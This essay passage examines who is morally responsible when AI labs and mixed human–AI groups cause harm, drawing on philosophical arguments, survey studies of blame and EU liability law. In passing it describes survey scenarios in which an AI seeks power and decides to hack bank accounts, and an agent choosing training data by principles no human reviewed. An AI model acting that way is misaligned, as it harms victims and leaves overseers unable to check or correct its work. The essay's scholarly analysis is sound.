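In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither groups nor robots are responsible. People create a group to serve their own purpose, and that purpose becomes the core of the group's values. They also design its procedures and keep control of what they each do on its behalf. List and Pettit emphasise that a group can hold attitudes its members don't share, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the members set the group up to work that way. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the group isn't autonomous enough for us to blame it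 fairly in its own right.

They grant that engineers might one day give a robot every ability a moral agent needs, including consciousness and emotions, but argue that it would still matter how the robot got its values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann loves to work twelve hours a day, while Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into having Ann's values. Although the two women now have the same values, Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

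For Mele, a value is compelled if a person can't get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot has a value of this kind. Even a robot that learns needs an objective before it can start, such as a reward function to maximise, and somebody else has to program that objective. A soldier's son who grew up to be a mercenary might later reject war and become a peace activist, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could reject its reward function.

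Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) also denies that robots can be partly responsible for what a group of people and machines does, arguing that this would require them to be moral agents.

The argument about rewards applies better to an optimizer than to a whole lab-pipeline system, which can drop a reward when the people in the slow loop decide it is bad. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that those people are then the responsible agents. That answer is convincing for a small team whose members chose its purpose and rules, but less so for a large lab whose staff inherited most of its procedures, where each person controls their own work but nobody controls the result.

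Their appeal to history could also excuse too many organisations. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, point out that outsiders often design or change organisations that we nevertheless hold responsible. In one of their cases, an organisation that has put its workers' safety first for years is forced into administration through no fault of its own. If the administrators reversed its values, a rule that excuses Beth would seem to excuse the organisation for whatever it did next. Collins and de Haan prefer to revise the rule. Likewise, we would probably still blame an AI lab for releasing a dangerous model if a new owner had abolished its safety goals the year before.

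### Where the people have to be

Storrs-Fox takes a position between List's and that of Hakli and Mäkelä. He thinks Boeing can grasp moral matters through its members, just as it builds planes through them. If AI agents replaced many of its engineers, inspectors and managers, the remaining people could still provide that grasp. But a group is culpable for an action only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that action. Storrs-Fox argues that this requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. A group of people and AI agents might therefore do something terrible without being culpable, if its people did not play such a role.

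The main difficulty is that he leaves open which roles people must fill. OpenAI's rule that staff pause suspicious activity when in doubt looks like a good candidate, because it puts people where they can prevent harm. At the other extreme, the AI agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* chose training data by principles that no human had to read. If a lab did all its research that way and asked one person to approve a summary at the end, that person might not know enough for the lab to be culpable for what the agents did. The lab could still be to blame for arranging its work so badly.

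Storrs-Fox's mixed groups have AI agents as members, so his account covers automated researchers but has little bearing on an optimizer. He suggests that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups, because the group can then take responsibility for what they do.

### Blaming the lab and blaming its staff

Treating the whole system as the agent might give executives an excuse. List warns against letting people escape the consequences of harmful decisions by claiming that "the algorithm did it", and a director could blame "the system" in the same way. But a group's responsibility doesn't remove its members' own responsibility. List assigns responsibility to people according to three roles, which can be matched to jobs in a lab.

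| Role | Who has it, according to List | Possible example in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Those who knowingly and willingly act for the group | A manager who launches a model despite a failed safety test |
| Authorizing | Directors, owners or regulators, for example | A board that approves the launch |
| Design | Those who set up the organisation or its rules | Whoever wrote the release rules |

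An engineer who repaired a data-loading program would have helped to cause the harm without playing any of these roles in the decision.

Blaming only individuals raises the opposite problem. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. List recounts that an inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but no one was held legally responsible in proportion to the disaster. A lab could cause harm in a similar way if its safety and product teams tested different configurations of a model and nobody compared the results. The lab's failure to check could be serious even if each person was only slightly at fault.

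A shortfall of this kind doesn't prove that there is another agent to blame. As List says, a hurricane can cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. The lab would still have to meet the conditions for responsibility.

One could also hold the lab's human staff responsible as a group and leave the AI out. Storrs-Fox replies that the people in a mixed group may not form an agent, any more than a company's left-handed employees do, because they have no goals or actions apart from the larger group. This reply is weaker for today's labs than for the future companies he has in mind. Researchers can meet, set goals and decide on a release without treating any AI system as a participant, so they are much better organised than the left-handed employees. His comparison would fit better if AI agents took over most of the planning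 and the remaining people worked in separate parts of the lab.

*Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* argues that human and algorithmic actions can become too intertwined for anyone to assign individual accountability, and that we therefore need models of collective accountability. How often this happens in a lab depends partly on its records. The K2 team, for example, distinguished automatic restarts from deliberate human changes in its report, which makes it easier to tell who or what did something during the run.

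### Whom people blame

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how people assign blame to different kinds of agent. They analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, who each read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

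Participants rated blame from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. The company received almost the same blame as the employee. When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than either. A robot that knew about the pollution also received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when an AI does real harm, people start looking for a human who is responsible.

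*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with participants in Britain and the United States. In each, somebody lost money because a person or an AI hacked bank accounts. Participants rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. The table gives the average blame in the second and third studies.

| What happened | Person | AI |
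|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI seeks power and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. When one party only asked for money, participants blamed whichever party decided to hack. Letting the AI have its own goal, as well as choose the means, made almost no difference to the blame.

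The fourth study added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored the results of its safety tests or never run any. Participants saw the company as an important cause in both cases, even though it was far removed from the theft. Mentioning the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. So a detailed list of a lab's components might lead people to blame its staff less, even if nobody described the whole system as an agent. None of the studies tested this on a lab, and Stuart and Kneer leave groups of people and AI systems for future work.

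These surveys can show whom people blame, but not what is an agent. Half the readers of the potato story were told that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so their willingness to say that the robot knew is no evidence that robots know things. Stuart and Kneer say that such results don't settle whether machines can deserve blame. They study the question because a widespread habit of blaming machines could become morally and legally important even if it were a mistake.

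### Liability without a verdict on agency

A court can make a company pay for harm without deciding whether the company and its pipeline are one agent. List discusses strict liability, under which an AI system's owner or operator pays for harm the system causes even if nobody was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies a form of strict liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The company can be liable as the manufacturer whether its optimizer was a tool or part of a larger agent.
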